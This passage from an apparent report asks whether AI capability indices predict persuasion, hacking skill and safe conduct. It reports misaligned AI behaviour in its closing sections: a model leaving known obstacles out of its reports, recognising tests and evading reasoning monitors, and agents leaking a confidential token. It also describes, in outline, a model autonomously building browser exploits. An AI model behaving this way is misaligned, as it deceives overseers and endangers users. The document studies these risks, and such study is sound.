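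A capability index predicts honesty poorly on all of these measures. It does predict accuracy, which people can easily mistake for honesty because a model with more knowledge makes fewer false statements when nothing pushes it to lie.

### Persuasion

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg et al., 2025) provides the best evidence on persuasion, comparing the effects of a model's size with those of its later training. The study measured how much conversations with AI models changed the political opinions of nearly 77,000 people in Britain, across 19 models and 707 issues.

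Training a model with ten times as much computing power made it about 1.6 percentage points more persuasive. The newer of two GPT-4o versions, released seven months apart, was 3.5 points more persuasive than the older one. Achieving that gain through computing power alone would have taken well over 100 times as much. The newer GPT-4o was also more persuasive than GPT-4.5, a larger model. Training models specifically to persuade increased their persuasiveness by up to 51%, and giving them instructions on how to persuade increased it by up to 27%.

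The experiments didn't test a capability index directly. Index scores tend to rise with computing power, so models with higher scores are probably somewhat more persuasive on average. But a developer could make a mid-ranked model much more persuasive without changing its index score, because neither the ECI nor the Intelligence Index includes a persuasion test. The methods that increased persuasion most also tended to make the models' claims less accurate, which could lower their scores on factual tests. An index is probably a weak guide to persuasiveness, and no one has tested how well it predicts persuasiveness for the models of late 2026.

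### Hacking

A model with about half the leader's index score can still be dangerous. GLM-5.3, an open model from the Chinese company Z.ai, scored 32 on version 5 of the Intelligence Index when the leader had 58. In November, Epoch AI reported that the model had built working attacks on six recent versions of the Firefox browser, for about $1,000 each and without human input.

The researchers ran the test offline in a sandbox. Software companies often publish a security fix before it has reached all their users, and the model used such fixes to work out how to attack browsers that didn't have them yet. One of its web pages could have stolen files from the computer of anyone who opened it in such a browser. The same approach failed on Chrome, though Epoch AI thinks it might work with better prompting or a stronger model.

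Special training probably explains some of this skill. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking as U.S. AI* (2026) reports that Z.ai let GLM-5.3 practise security tasks in controlled environments. The model scored 84.5% on CyberGym, a test of finding known vulnerabilities, and beat Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. On ExploitBench, it trailed those two but beat the other models Z.ai tested. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* says the company delayed releasing the model's weights because of the security risk.

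In outside tests, GLM-5.3 isn't unusually good at hacking for an open model. It scored 160 on the Cyber ECI, between GPT-5.4 (157) and GPT-5.5 (162), while Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra both scored 171. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* says this result puts it 6 to 7 months behind the best closed models. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK's AI Security Institute, reports a lag of 4 to 7 months for two slightly older open models on the institute's own tests. For general ability, Epoch AI and Mozilla both estimated a lag of about four months.

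These figures suggest that the general indices were roughly right to place GLM-5.3 months, rather than years, behind the leaders. But the total score doesn't show that a model in that position can already do serious damage. Revisions make the danger even harder to judge from the total, since version 5 nearly tripled the gap between GLM-5.3 and GPT-6 Astra although neither model's hacking ability had changed.

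An index ranks models by hacking ability fairly well, but it is a poor guide to whether a particular model is dangerous. The claim about ranking is the less certain of the two, because the Firefox test covers a single model and some Cyber ECI scores rest on only a few tests. A useful next experiment would test models from across the index on the same browsers and find the lowest index score at which the attacks begin to work.

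### Care, test awareness and the behaviour nobody has compared

Agents with a high success rate can still be careless. In ShellBench, agents broke at least one safety requirement in 15.7% of attempts, including about 10% of the attempts that otherwise got the right result. In one task, agents failed to hide a confidential bank token 18.6% of the time. GPT-6 Astra had the highest score for completing tasks. The 15.7% figure combines all the models, so it doesn't show whether models with higher index scores are more careful.

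Comparing OpenAI's latest models gives some idea of how safety-related behaviour changes as capability rises. GPT-6.2 Astra did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most of OpenAI's alignment tests, but it was more likely to leave known obstacles out of its reports. It also showed more signs of recognising that it was being tested, and in some tests it was better at evading software that monitors a model's reasoning. OpenAI found it less resistant to jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safety training) and adjusted which requests it refuses.

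The comparison shows that a model can gain about 5 ECI points without behaving better. It doesn't show that capability causes worse conduct, because it covers only two closely related OpenAI models, whose training may differ in many ways. Models from other leading companies have similar weaknesses. The nonprofit Far.ai examined xAI's Grok 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and found hundreds of jailbreaks that work on many kinds of request, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*.

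No one has tested whether the indices predict deliberate underperformance, resource acquisition or coordination among AI systems. Li and colleagues found that different conduct tests rank different models as safest. This is a reason to expect little from the indices, because a single index can't match all of the rankings if the tests rank the same models in unrelated ways.

Settling the question would take more models than researchers have used so far. With 20 independent models, a rank correlation of about 0.45 would be statistically significant, but with five, only a perfect correlation would be. The nine models in the Carnegie Mellon experiment came from only five companies. Models from one company share training data and methods, so another Claude or GPT model adds much less evidence than a model from a new developer.
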